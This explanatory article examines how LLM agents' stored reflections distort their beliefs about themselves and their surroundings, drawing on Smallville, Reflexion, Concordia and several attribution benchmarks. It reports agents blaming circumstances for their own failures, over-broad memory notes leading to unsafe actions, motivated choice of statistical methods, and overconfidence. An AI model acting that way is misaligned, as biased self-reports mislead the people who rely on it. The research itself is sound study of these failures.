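# How reflection distorts an AI agent's beliefs about itself and its environment

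## How agents write about themselves and their surroundings

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program prompts the model with a description of the current situation, carries out the action the model outputs, and includes the result in the next prompt. The agent's environment is everything it acts on or learns from, including websites, files, tools, users and other agents. A trajectory is the raw record of one attempt at a task, with the agent's actions and the environment's responses in order.

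Many agents also write reflections on their trajectories. A reflection is a written conclusion that an agent draws from what happened and keeps for later use. It can be about the agent itself ("I tend to skip required fields"), its surroundings ("this site logs users out after ten minutes"), or both. Because the agent later acts on its reflections, an error in one can affect its behaviour long after the event that prompted it. A further question is whether an error about the surroundings can also distort what the agent believes about itself, or the reverse.

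### Why agents need written memory

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in most agents the weights don't change between tasks. The model therefore starts every call with only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces recurring reasoning errors in agents to this lack of state. The prompt also has limited room, so a long history won't fit. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that, without memory, rediscovers the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

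The usual remedy is a memory store, where a program keeps the agent's text outside the model's weights. In Luo and colleagues' formal description, the model chooses each action based on its fixed instructions, the current observation, and whatever text the program has retrieved from the store for that observation. A stored reflection therefore reaches the model only as text in the prompt, alongside the instructions and the latest observation.

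Du describes an update step that runs after each action and uses the old memory, the input, the action and the environment's feedback to produce the new memory. This step can summarise, merge or delete entries as well as add them. The agent's actions determine what it writes down, and those entries affect its later actions, so one bad write "can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim through a web form. It fills in the fields and clicks the submit button, but the page looks the same as before. The click may have missed the button, a required field further up may be empty, the server may be slow, or the claim may have gone through without any confirmation. The trajectory doesn't show which of these happened. The agent still writes the note "The submit button on this site does not work", and the program saves it.

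A week later the agent returns to the site, and the program retrieves the note because it mentions the site. The prompt no longer includes the unchanged page, only the agent's conclusion. The agent may skip the button and email the claim instead. If it had written "I am unreliable with web forms", it might have handed the task to a person, on this site and on others. The plain record, "I clicked submit and the page did not change", would not have supported either choice.

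### A memory stream and a cached character

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the two early designs that later agents still copy. Its simulated village, Smallville, had 25 characters that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers wrote a one-paragraph biography for each character, and the program split it at the semicolons and stored each phrase as one of the character's first memories.

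From then on, the character's observations, plans and reflections all go into a single list, the memory stream. Each entry holds a sentence of plain English and the times it was created and last accessed. The sample entries for Isabella Rodriguez, who works in a café, include "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". Entries have the same format whether they describe the character or her surroundings, with no label to tell the two kinds apart.

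The stream soon outgrows the prompt, so the program scores every entry and passes on the top ones. The score is a sum of three parts, which the program first rescales to run from 0 to 1 and then weights equally:

- Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval. An entry that lies untouched for a week keeps about 43 per cent of its value before rescaling.
- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the entry is new, on a scale from "purely mundane" to "extremely poignant".
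- Relevance is the similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them.

Each retrieval resets a note's recency clock, so a note that a character consults often continues to count as recent, even if it is false.

Agents reflect two or three times per simulated day. The program adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. That takes 76 events with a score of 2, such as tidying a room, or 19 with a score of 8, such as asking someone on a date. The model first reads the 100 newest entries and writes three questions they could answer, such as what topic Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, is passionate about. The program searches for entries relevant to each question, and the model uses the results to write insights, citing the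 entries behind each one. For example, the insight "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification" cites four entries.

The program stores the insight in the same stream, with pointers to the entries cited as evidence. A person can follow the pointers, but no step in the design checks whether those entries support the insight. Later reflections can also cite earlier ones, so the more abstract conclusions are several inferences removed from anything the character observed.

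At regular intervals the program searches the stream for the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feeling about recent progress in life. The model summarises the results, and the program joins the summaries to the character's name, age and traits and caches the resulting self-description. The prompts for planning the day, reacting to events, holding conversations and choosing where to go all include it. An entry about the refrigerator enters one of these prompts only if its score is high enough at the time, whereas the self-description is always included. Knowledge of the village's layout is stored separately, in a tree of the places and objects each character has seen. The tree goes out of date when the character leaves an area and updates when it returns.

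Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the characters after two simulated days. A hundred participants ranked the answers by believability, comparing the full design with three cut-down versions and with human crowdworkers who played the same characters. On TrueSkill, a rating system that generalises chess ratings, the full design scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, the crowdworkers 22.95, and the version with no access to the memory stream 21.21. Reflection clearly made the answers more believable. But believability is a goal for game characters and is only loosely tied to accuracy, even though the participants could look through each character's memories. The ratings also combine questions about the self with questions about plans, other people and emergencies.

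Park and colleagues ran the village with the full design throughout and withheld the reflections only at the interviews, so their experiment cannot show how the characters would have behaved in the village without reflection. Du nevertheless reports that without it, the characters began repeating themselves within 48 simulated hours.

The errors that Park and colleagues list are more informative. Isabella correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Other characters kept suggesting ideas for her Valentine's Day party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. When an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it, although that interest was not part of her original character. In this single anecdote, other characters' suggestions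 became part of how Isabella described herself. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the characters too agreeable.

### A written post-mortem after each failure

Smallville's characters reflect on ordinary life and get no signal about whether they acted correctly. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other founding design, is for tasks that an agent can fail. An Actor model attempts the task, and an Evaluator scores the trajectory. If the score indicates failure, a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, then writes a note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The program adds this note to memory, resets the environment and lets the Actor try again with the note in its prompt. It usually keeps one to three notes, so a false note stays until newer ones replace it.

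The experiment tested the design on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household environments. ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so the experiment added a rule for spotting failure. The agent had to reflect if the same action had brought the same response more than three times, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 further trials, the agent completed 130 of the tasks. A baseline agent that restarted without notes after each failure stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Its common mistake was believing that it was holding an object it had never picked up.

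One published trajectory resembles the case of the submit button. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1, picked up the mug and went to desk 2, which had no lamp. It tried to use the lamp there twice, and both times got the reply "Nothing happens". In its note, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

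The agent seems to have failed because it was standing at the wrong desk, and the useful part of its note seems to have been the fact about the room. Its criticism of its own plan made no visible difference. This explanation fits the trajectory better than the one Shinn and colleagues give, that the agent corrected its reasoning. Success on the next attempt is therefore weak evidence that a reflection correctly identified the cause of a failure.

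The programming experiments show that the notes depend on outside evidence. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60 per cent. With self-reflection and tests that the agent wrote and ran, it solved 68 per cent. With tests but no written reflection it solved 60 per cent, and with reflection but no tests it solved 52 per cent, because the agent could not tell when its code was already right and went on making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, though the direction is plausible. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes did not help.

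### Three questions before each action

Neither founding design assigns statements about the agent and statements about its surroundings to separate stores, as some later ones do. Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of people, at least asks for them separately. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took its basic pattern from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as though they were answering three questions:

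1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. How would someone like me act in a situation like this one?

In Concordia, each question can become a component, a small module that holds a short text. To update a component, the program searches the agent's memory and asks the model for a new answer. One of the library's examples puts four friends in a snowed-in pub, where two of them are in a dispute over a crashed car. It runs the four agents on only these three components.

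The third question is worded so that its answer depends on the first two. Suppose the agent with the expense claim answers the first question with "I am on a site with a broken submit button" and the second with "I am someone who struggles with web forms". Asking a person for help is then a sensible answer to the third. The model can reason correctly at this last step and still choose the wrong action, because it works from the components' texts and receives the raw memory only if a component passes it on.

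The first two answers can also affect each other. In the mathematical description of the Concordia library, the model writes a component's new text from the memory and the current texts of all the components, so a judgement about the agent's surroundings can influence its answer about itself. Concordia updates components concurrently by default, so the order in which they change is not fixed. Vezhnevets and colleagues did not measure how often one answer alters another, and they left it to future work to check whether agents show the traits in their descriptions.

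The design makes such errors easier to locate because each run can log every component's text beside every action. If an action was unreasonable given those texts, the model's last step was at fault. Otherwise, an auditor should look for the mistake in the components. For the expense claim, that means the entry about the broken button or the one about the agent's own skill.

### What agents do in 2026

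The early designs remain in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, teaches the Smallville architecture with a short file on the character's traits and lifestyle in every prompt. The home-automation agents in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) run Reflexion's loop on a shorter cycle. An evaluator scores the record after each action, and if the score is zero, the model writes a plan. The memory holds at most three plans.

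Newer systems compress what they keep further. Luo and colleagues describe a development in three stages. Storage preserves trajectories almost unchanged, reflection critiques and corrects them, and what they call experience condenses many similar trajectories into a few general rules. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects the date format three times, and the agent stores the rule that the user prefers the day first. In the same way, an agent could turn three unexplained failures to submit a form into a rule about the site or about itself.

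Systems also differ in the evidence they reflect on. Luo and colleagues distinguish introspective reflection, in which the model reviews a trajectory using only its own knowledge, from reflection that relies on signals from the environment. They regard the second kind as a protection against hallucination. After the failed click, an introspective agent rereads its log and chooses the most likely explanation, while an agent that uses environmental signals checks the list of submitted claims.

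Memory systems also differ in who decides what enters the store, which Du considers perhaps the most consequential aspect of memory design and the least discussed. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns. Others, like MemGPT, give the model tools for saving and searching its memory and let it choose when to use them. Agentic Memory, a system from 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard entries, so whether the model keeps the note about the submit button depends on what training rewarded.

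## What counts as a belief about the self, and what counts as contamination

Whether fixed rules or the model itself decides what enters a memory store, the entries are sentences in plain English, and their grammar is a poor guide to what they are about. After the failed click on the expense form, the agent could have written any of these notes:

- "The button is broken" is an environment belief, a statement about how the surroundings are or how they respond.
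- "I clicked and nothing happened" is a record of the agent's own action and what followed.
- "I am bad at forms" is a self-description, a statement about the agent's abilities, habits, values or identity.
- "This site cannot be used by agents" is a statement of fit, about how well an agent and an environment work together.

Here, "belief" means a pattern of responses that fits what psychological theory predicts of a belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and makes no claim about experience. In this sense, an agent believes that a button is broken if it says so when asked and stops clicking it.

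### Sorting the hard cases

One way to sort a note is to imagine changing either the agent or the site. A true environment belief stays true if a different agent uses the same site, and a true self-description stays true if the same agent moves to a different site. A statement of fit can become false after either change. A record describes one past event, so neither change affects it.

By this test, "the button is broken" is ambiguous. If the button fails for every visitor, the note is an environment belief. If it works for a person with a mouse but doesn't respond to clicks generated by the agent's software, the note is about the fit between the agent and the page, even though it doesn't mention the agent. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular animal. Similarly, a button may let one visitor submit a form but not another.

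*LiveAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of 104 real-world challenges, includes failures of both sorts. Some tasks failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file, even though the agent had planned the steps correctly. In another task, the agent reached an unfamiliar website but could not find the sub-entry for the data it needed. That looks like a problem of fit between the agent and the site, since the site itself worked.

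Environment beliefs also differ in how long they should last. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that keeps beliefs about the present situation, which the program resets for each new attempt, and beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, which carry over. "The button is grey" describes a situation, while "the button stays grey until every required field is full" describes how the site responds. The agent with the expense claim turned a single observation into a standing rule about the site.

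Even a plain report such as "I clicked and nothing happened" can contain an inference in each half. The agent sent a click to some point on the screen, which may not have been on the button. "Nothing happened" means only that the page looked the same. A stricter record would give the click's coordinates and the next screenshot.

*My FAULT* (2026) describes an agent that formed a false belief despite an accurate record of its actions. The agent had to deliver a hot tomato to a side table in a text-based household. It tried three times to heat the tomato and each time received the reply "Nothing happens", yet it later assumed that the tomato was hot. It then examined the tomato, found it cold, heated it and finished the task.

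The meaning of "I am bad at forms" depends on what "I" includes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by its goal, its memory, the component that works out what to do, and the interface through which it acts and observes. If that interface sends every click ten pixels too low, the fault is inside the agent by Foster's definition, but outside it in this report, which counts tools as part of the environment. The choice matters in practice because a self-description the agent wrote while its click tool was faulty will still be in the memory store after an engineer repairs the tool.

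The four kinds depend only on what a statement is about, and an agent can hold a belief that isn't about itself. The note about the button therefore doesn't count as a belief about the self, even though Foster also treats memory as part of an agent's continuing identity, which would make the note part of the self.

"This site cannot be used by agents" generalises from one agent's experience to every agent. The trajectory supports something much narrower, such as "I have not managed to submit a claim here". In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) define this kind of gap by comparing the situations a note covers with those in which the history behind it justifies the lesson. They rated 599 notes that agents had written after users asked them to stop seeking confirmation for small coding chores, and found that 93 per cent were broader than the user's instruction.

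They also tested whether raw records are safer than notes. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in under 1 per cent of simulated high-stakes episodes. The rate was 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the model and the type of task, when the prompt included the transcript of an earlier chore, and 35 to 81 per cent when it included the agent's own note about the chore instead. So a raw record usually misleads a model less than its own written conclusion does, but the model can still draw too broad a lesson from the record as it reads.

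### Is a self-model part of a world model?

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) count the self-model as one of seven parts of an agent's world model. The other six cover facts about the world, tools and their effects, how the environment responds, other agents and users, the task, and cause and effect. They include a record in the world model if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. A note that the agent often misclicks qualifies, and so does a note that the server is slow. The agent should revise either note when observations contradict it. Upreti and colleagues call the division an organising choice and accept that the parts overlap.

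The case for a difference in kind comes from asking what each model has to predict. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define three models over the same history of actions and observations:

- An environment model predicts future observations, given any future actions.
- An agent model predicts future actions, given any future observations.
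- A joint model predicts the whole exchange between one particular agent and one particular environment.

In each model, two histories are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions, and the three models generally group histories differently. For example, someone may know enough to predict how the expense site will respond to any click, but not where the agent will click.

Their example is a hidden switch with two positions. One action resets the switch by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and each produces a noisy reading of the switch. A model that predicts the readings for every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each reading taken while the switch is left alone adds evidence about its position. But the agent is a simple controller that never leaves the switch alone more than twice in a row, so a joint model of the controller and switch needs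 only five states.

Baltieri and colleagues studied ideal predictors of small systems and did not test language models, but one of their theorems is relevant to reflection. The joint model fully determines any environment model that covers only the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always clicks the left edge of a button can learn what clicks on the left edge do, but it can't learn from its own trajectories whether the rest of the button works. It learns mainly about the fit between its behavior and the site, even if it records the lesson as a fact about the site.

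An agent's description of itself can impair the ability it describes, whereas believing that a button is broken doesn't break it. Wu and colleagues trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from the point of view of someone who believes they are incapable. They trained other copies on reactions to the same events written from the opposite point of view. When the models had to answer factual questions, both versions got about the same number right. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly.

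A self-model can be part of a world model, as Upreti and colleagues propose, but its entries need different evidence and handling from the other entries. For reflection, tracking what each entry is about matters more than whether the collection is called one model or two.

### Why one failure cannot settle the blame

The agent expects its click to submit the claim because it believes that the button works and that the click will land on it. If the claim isn't submitted, that is evidence that at least one of these beliefs is false, but it doesn't show which.

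Full logs don't always show why an agent failed. *RoboQuest* (2026) sorted the failures of robot agents that ran on GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For some failures, the data could not show whether the agent had failed to foresee a consequence or had bumped into an object by accident. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. To find the cause of a confirmed failure, the system replays it where possible, varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. It keeps the label "unknown" when the replays don't isolate a cause.

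An agent in the middle of a task can rarely rerun events like this, but it can reason about probabilities. Suppose that 5 per cent of submit buttons are broken and that a click on a broken button fails 95 per cent of the time. If the button works, the click fails only when the agent misses, which happens at some misclick rate *m*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

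P(broken, given one failed click) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × *m*)

The term 0.05 × 0.95 is the chance that the button is broken and the click fails, and 0.95 × *m* is the chance that the button works and the agent misses it. Suppose the agent believes it misclicks 2 per cent of the time, but its true rate is 30 per cent.

| What the agent has seen | Belief in a broken button at a 2% misclick rate | Belief in a broken button at a 30% misclick rate |
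|---|---|---|
| No clicks yet | 5% | 5% |
| One failed click | 71% | 14% |
| Three independent failures | over 99.9% | 63% |
| One failed click, repeated exactly twice more | 71% | 14% |

After one failure the agent is fairly confident that the button is broken, when it should still think the button probably works. Its observation and arithmetic are correct, so the error comes entirely from a false belief about itself. A mistake in this direction is plausible, since *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded on only 22 per cent of tasks. Those figures are for whole tasks, however, and are little help in estimating the size of the error for single clicks.

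The last row of the table covers an agent that repeats the same misclick. If it clicks the same wrong point every time because it has misjudged the button's position, the second and third failures were certain once the first had happened, so they add no evidence and should not change its belief. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a model that failed to put a cloth in a cabinet and then repeated the identical action for more than 30 steps, which is much closer to one observation than to 30.

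Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the agent misreads the layout of 20 per cent of pages, and misses every click on those pages and one click in eight on the rest. Its overall misclick rate is still 30 per cent. But three failures raise the probability of a broken button to only 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if its misclicks were independent.

Pressing Enter or looking at the list of submitted claims would therefore be more useful than clicking again. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) calls actions "epistemic" when their main purpose is to reduce uncertainty about the current state. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), an agent can use a step to check one of its stored beliefs against the environment, though extra checks may leave fewer steps for the task.

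By the same reasoning, evidence about the environment should change the agent's beliefs about itself. Suppose the agent thinks its misclick rate is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 30 per cent. One failed click should raise its belief in the higher rate from 50 to 83 per cent, and its belief that the button is broken from 5 to 25 per cent. If it then learns that the button works, its belief in the higher rate should rise to 94 per cent. If it learns instead that the button is broken, that belief should return to 50 per cent, because the click would have failed at either misclick rate.

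Some dependence between the two kinds of belief is therefore rational. An agent that never let its self-description affect its view of the button, or the reverse, would be ignoring relevant information.

### Contamination as the excess

Contamination occurs when text about an agent changes its beliefs about its environment, or text about the environment changes its beliefs about itself, in a way the evidence does not warrant. This definition is original to this reference, but the method for measuring contamination comes from published experiments.

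An experimenter can measure how beliefs about the self contaminate beliefs about the environment by holding the evidence fixed, changing the text about the agent, and comparing the resulting beliefs about the environment. Contamination is the observed difference minus the difference that the evidence justifies. The measurement is cleanest when the justified difference is zero. For example, a prompt might include a log of the agent's last 100 clicks, 30 of which missed. One version of the prompt adds the sentence "I almost never misclick", and the other adds "I often misclick". The log already gives the rate, so the agent should put the chance of a broken button at about 14 per cent in both versions. If it answers 71 per cent in one and 14 per cent in the other, the 57-point gap is contamination.

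Without the log, the sentence would be the agent's only information about its aim. Part of the gap would then be justified, and how much would depend on how reliable such sentences usually are.

To measure contamination from environment to self, an evaluator changes the prompt's text about the environment and keeps the log the same. Adding a note that the site is badly built, for example, should leave the agent's estimate of its own misclick rate at about 30 per cent. If the estimate moves, the note has contaminated the agent's description of itself.

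In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) ran a swap similar to the one from self to environment. They stopped models after they had reasoned about a question, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let them continue. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, and the sentence carried no information about the question. Across nine open-weight models and two tasks, the expression of doubt made models call a tool for help more often, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. A median of 42 per cent of these changes in tool use suited what the model could do unaided, only 2 points better than random selection. The experiment measured an action, though, and a full test of contamination would also have to measure the models' beliefs about the environment.

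Wu and colleagues found something closer to that outcome. After training on first-person reactions, their models changed their judgements about themselves and about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data, by similar amounts. The models' explanations of events also shifted towards the trained belief. Other people are part of an agent's environment, so a change in self-belief spread to beliefs about the environment. But this change came from training, which alters a model's weights, whereas contamination as defined here comes from text. Placing a belief in the prompt did reproduce the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so a similar spread from stored notes is plausible but not demonstrated.

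The memory experiments by Liang and colleagues show how large an unwarranted effect can be. In one of them, users described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through, and the models wrote notes about the conversation. With those notes in a later prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 asserted flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent without them. None of that increase was justified, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on the user's history. This supports only the method, because the experiment measured judgements of the user's work and did not compare beliefs about the agent with beliefs about its surroundings.

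Measurement is harder when the swapped text ought to have some effect. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, faced this problem when studying beliefs about the world. Four agents analysed medical data that were identical except for the exposure's label, which was alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". Yang had first measured how likely the agents thought each exposure was to cause a certain cancer. The data showed that the exposure was harmful, and GLM-5.2 reached that conclusion in every alcohol run but in only 12 per cent of vaccine runs. That gap alone doesn't prove bias, since a careful analyst with a strong prior belief can also demand more evidence before changing it.

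So Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless. An unsuitable statistical adjustment that had hidden the harm in the original data now made the exposure look harmful. An agent that chose its method because of what it knew about vaccines or alcohol should have made the same choices in both datasets. Instead, GLM-5.2 preferred the unsuitable method more often for vaccines than for alcohol in the original data (72 against 40 per cent), and more often for alcohol than for vaccines in the new data (20 against 0 per cent). Its choice of method followed the answer it already favoured. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, and GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the unsuitable method in either dataset. A similar reversal could help to distinguish contamination from the sensible use of a self-description.

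### Hallucination, ordinary error and persona drift

A hallucination is content that a model produces without support, such as a note that a confirmation email arrived when none did. It can occur without any text of the other kind to trigger it. Contamination can occur without any invented event, as when every observation in the notes is accurate but the agent is far too confident that a button is broken. A contaminated belief can even be true by luck, if the button happens to be broken.

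The agent with the cold tomato made an ordinary error. It had a false belief about its surroundings, but nothing in the reported steps suggests that a self-description caused it. Reasonable beliefs can also be wrong. If an agent knows its true misclick rate and puts the chance of a broken button at 14 per cent, the button will still sometimes be broken.

Persona drift is a gradual change in the character or commitments that an agent displays over a long interaction. Upreti and colleagues treat persona consistency as a test of an agent's memory, and note that slow drift can be seen only by watching the agent over an extended period. Drift can have many causes, including a user's request for a different tone. Contamination is a difference between two versions of the same moment, with the evidence held fixed, and it can occur in a single step.

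The two can overlap when an agent's self-description gradually changes because of text about its surroundings. In Smallville, Isabella's new interest in English literature may be an example. Testing this would require running the village again without anyone suggesting a Shakespeare reading, to see whether she still claimed the interest.

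## Whether agents blame themselves or their surroundings

Before an agent can write a note about a failure, it has to decide what caused the failure. Attribution means assigning an outcome to the agent (an internal cause) or to its surroundings (an external cause). For the failed click on the expense form, an internal attribution leads to a note like "I am bad at forms", and an external one leads to a note like "the button is broken". If something other than the evidence biases attributions toward one kind of cause, notes that blame that cause will accumulate in the memory store.

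In 1972 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by their character. They called this the actor-observer asymmetry. For example, someone who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who had to wait thinks the latecomer is lazy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this asymmetry in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*.

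### Two hundred failures without a right answer

The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark consists of 200 short records of failed interactions in ten domains, such as coding, translation and customer service. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure debatable. In half of them, a person makes a request and an agent carries it out. In the other half, a planning agent instructs an executing agent.

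In one record, Agent A asks Agent B to "clean up the code" in a file. Agent B removes the unused imports and functions and reports that 12 lines are gone, but it doesn't update any tests. Agent A probably also wanted the program to keep working as before, but didn't say so. The request was vague, and Agent B didn't ask what it meant.

The model under test reads each record twice. In the coding example, one prompt describes the model as Agent B and the history as its own work, while the other describes it as a reviewer and the history as another agent's work. Both prompts include the same record and the same request to analyse the primary cause. The model has to choose between an internal and an external cause. In both roles, "internal" means the executing agent was at fault.

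The model can give the same answer in both roles or change its answer with the role. In an externalising shift, it blames the circumstances when the work is supposedly its own and the agent when it is the reviewer. A reverse shift is the opposite. Each cell below gives the percentage of records, first for those with a human user and then for those with another agent.

| Model | Externalising shift | Reverse shift | Internal in both roles | External in both roles |
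|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 / 23 | 1 / 3 | 94 / 42 | 0 / 32 |
| GPT-5 | 22 / 23 | 1 / 10 | 72 / 33 | 5 / 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 / 23 | 1 / 5 | 79 / 32 | 3 / 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 / 31 | 2 / 8 | 83 / 31 | 2 / 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 / 25 | 3 / 4 | 74 / 28 | 5 / 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 / 29 | 4 / 3 | 51 / 32 | 16 / 36 |

If the answers changed only because of randomness in the models' output, the two kinds of shift would be about equally common. Externalising shifts are more common in all twelve comparisons, so the role seems to matter. The exception may be GPT-5.1 with human users, which changed its answer on only six records. Those changes split five to one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time.

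Li and colleagues report that swapping the role triggers the asymmetry in over 20 per cent of cases for most models. All six models exceed 20 per cent in cases with other agents, but only GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B do in cases with human users. They also read GPT-5.1's rate of 5 per cent with human users as a sign that more capable models have a milder bias. The cases with other agents don't support this, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini all have a rate of 23 per cent. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.1 blames the agent almost every time a human user is involved, so swapping the role can change few of its answers.

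Whether the other party is a human or an agent seems to affect blame even more than the model's role does. When the prompt presented the work as its own, GPT-5.1 blamed the circumstances in 5 per cent of the records with human users and 55 per cent of those with other agents. When the prompt made it the reviewer, it still blamed the circumstances in 35 per cent of the records with other agents. For every model except Qwen3-4B, the difference between human and agent partners was larger than the difference between roles.

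This comparison is less controlled than the swap of roles, because the two halves of the benchmark use different scenarios. A user who leaves a detail out of a casual request may deserve less blame than a planner who gives poor instructions. GPT-5.1 also wrote the human records to a set pattern, in which the assistant follows the literal request but misses what the user wanted, and this may make the assistant look at fault. To isolate the partner's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the records fixed and change only whether the request came from a person or an agent.

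Even swapping the roles changes both whose work the model judges and whether its job is to find faults. A fairer test would make the model a reviewer in both prompts, once of its own work and once of another agent's. The records may also understate the effect, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models are most lenient towards actions they have just generated, and here the models were only told that the work was theirs.

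### Why these shifts are not errors

In the coding example, blaming the vague request and blaming Agent B are both defensible. If a model blames the request in one role and Agent B in the other, neither answer is a mistake, but the inconsistency shows that something other than the record influenced at least one of them. Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, and GPT-5.1's consistent blame of the agent could be unfair in many of the 94 records.

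*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that how an observer attributes a failure depends on what they think a correct run would have looked like. It proposes collecting several reasoned attributions for each failure instead of naming a single decisive step.

The forced choice also doesn't show how far a judgement moved. A model may change its answer if the probability it gives to the vague request being the main cause is 51 per cent in one role and 49 per cent in the other, but it would keep the same answer if the probability fell from 95 to 55 per cent. Asking for a probability would show the size of the change, as in the earlier example of the broken button. It would also come close to a test of contamination, because the evidence stays fixed while the text about the agent changes.

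The label "internal" also doesn't specify what sort of note the agent would write. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a scheme from the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who separated the locus of a cause (internal or external) from its stability over time and from whether the agent could have acted otherwise. The benchmark covers only locus. "I misread this request" and "I am careless with code" are both internal, but the second describes a lasting trait and would do more harm if the agent retrieved it in a later task.

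### When the cause is known

For the second part of their work, Li and colleagues needed failures with a cause they could check. They used FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, and Spider, where a model has to turn questions into database queries. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, first retrieved evidence and then wrote a program to compute the answer. Both datasets specify which evidence each question needs, so every case gets one of three labels:

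- External, if the retrieved evidence was incomplete.
- Internal, if the evidence was complete but the answer was wrong.
- Correct, if the evidence was complete and the answer was right.

The model under test judges each case from the position of the second step, which does not control the retrieval. The labels are therefore checkable, but by convention a case with incomplete evidence is labelled external even if the program was also faulty.

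In ordinary reflection, a model reads a case and diagnoses it. With this method, three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters picked the right label for 44 to 53 per cent of FinQA cases and 34 to 48 per cent of Spider cases. Two-role reflection, which prompts the model as an executor and as an observer, changed these scores by −1 to +8 percentage points.

Li and colleagues' alternative, ReTAS, trains a model to reason in three steps based on the philosophy of Johann Gottlieb Fichte. The thesis is the first reaction that fits the role, such as an executor's claim that information is missing. In the antithesis, the model checks this reaction against the evidence. In the synthesis, it gives the label and chooses whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

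GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples. For each question it produced one line of reasoning that started from a defensive executor and one that started from a critical reviewer, and both had to end with the same label. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The model generated eight responses to each question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score was:

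reward = format + 2 × label + 4 × answer

The table shows how each added reward changed the results for the same 4-billion-parameter model. The "format" reward is for following the three steps, "label" is for the right attribution, and "answer" is for the right final answer. The last row is the score from always giving the dataset's most common label.

| Method | FinQA accuracy | FinQA externalising shift | Spider accuracy | Spider externalising shift |
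|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reflection | 51.2% | – | 33.0% | – |
| Two-role reflection | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three-step prompt, no training | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Full ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |
| Always the most common label | 42.1% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |

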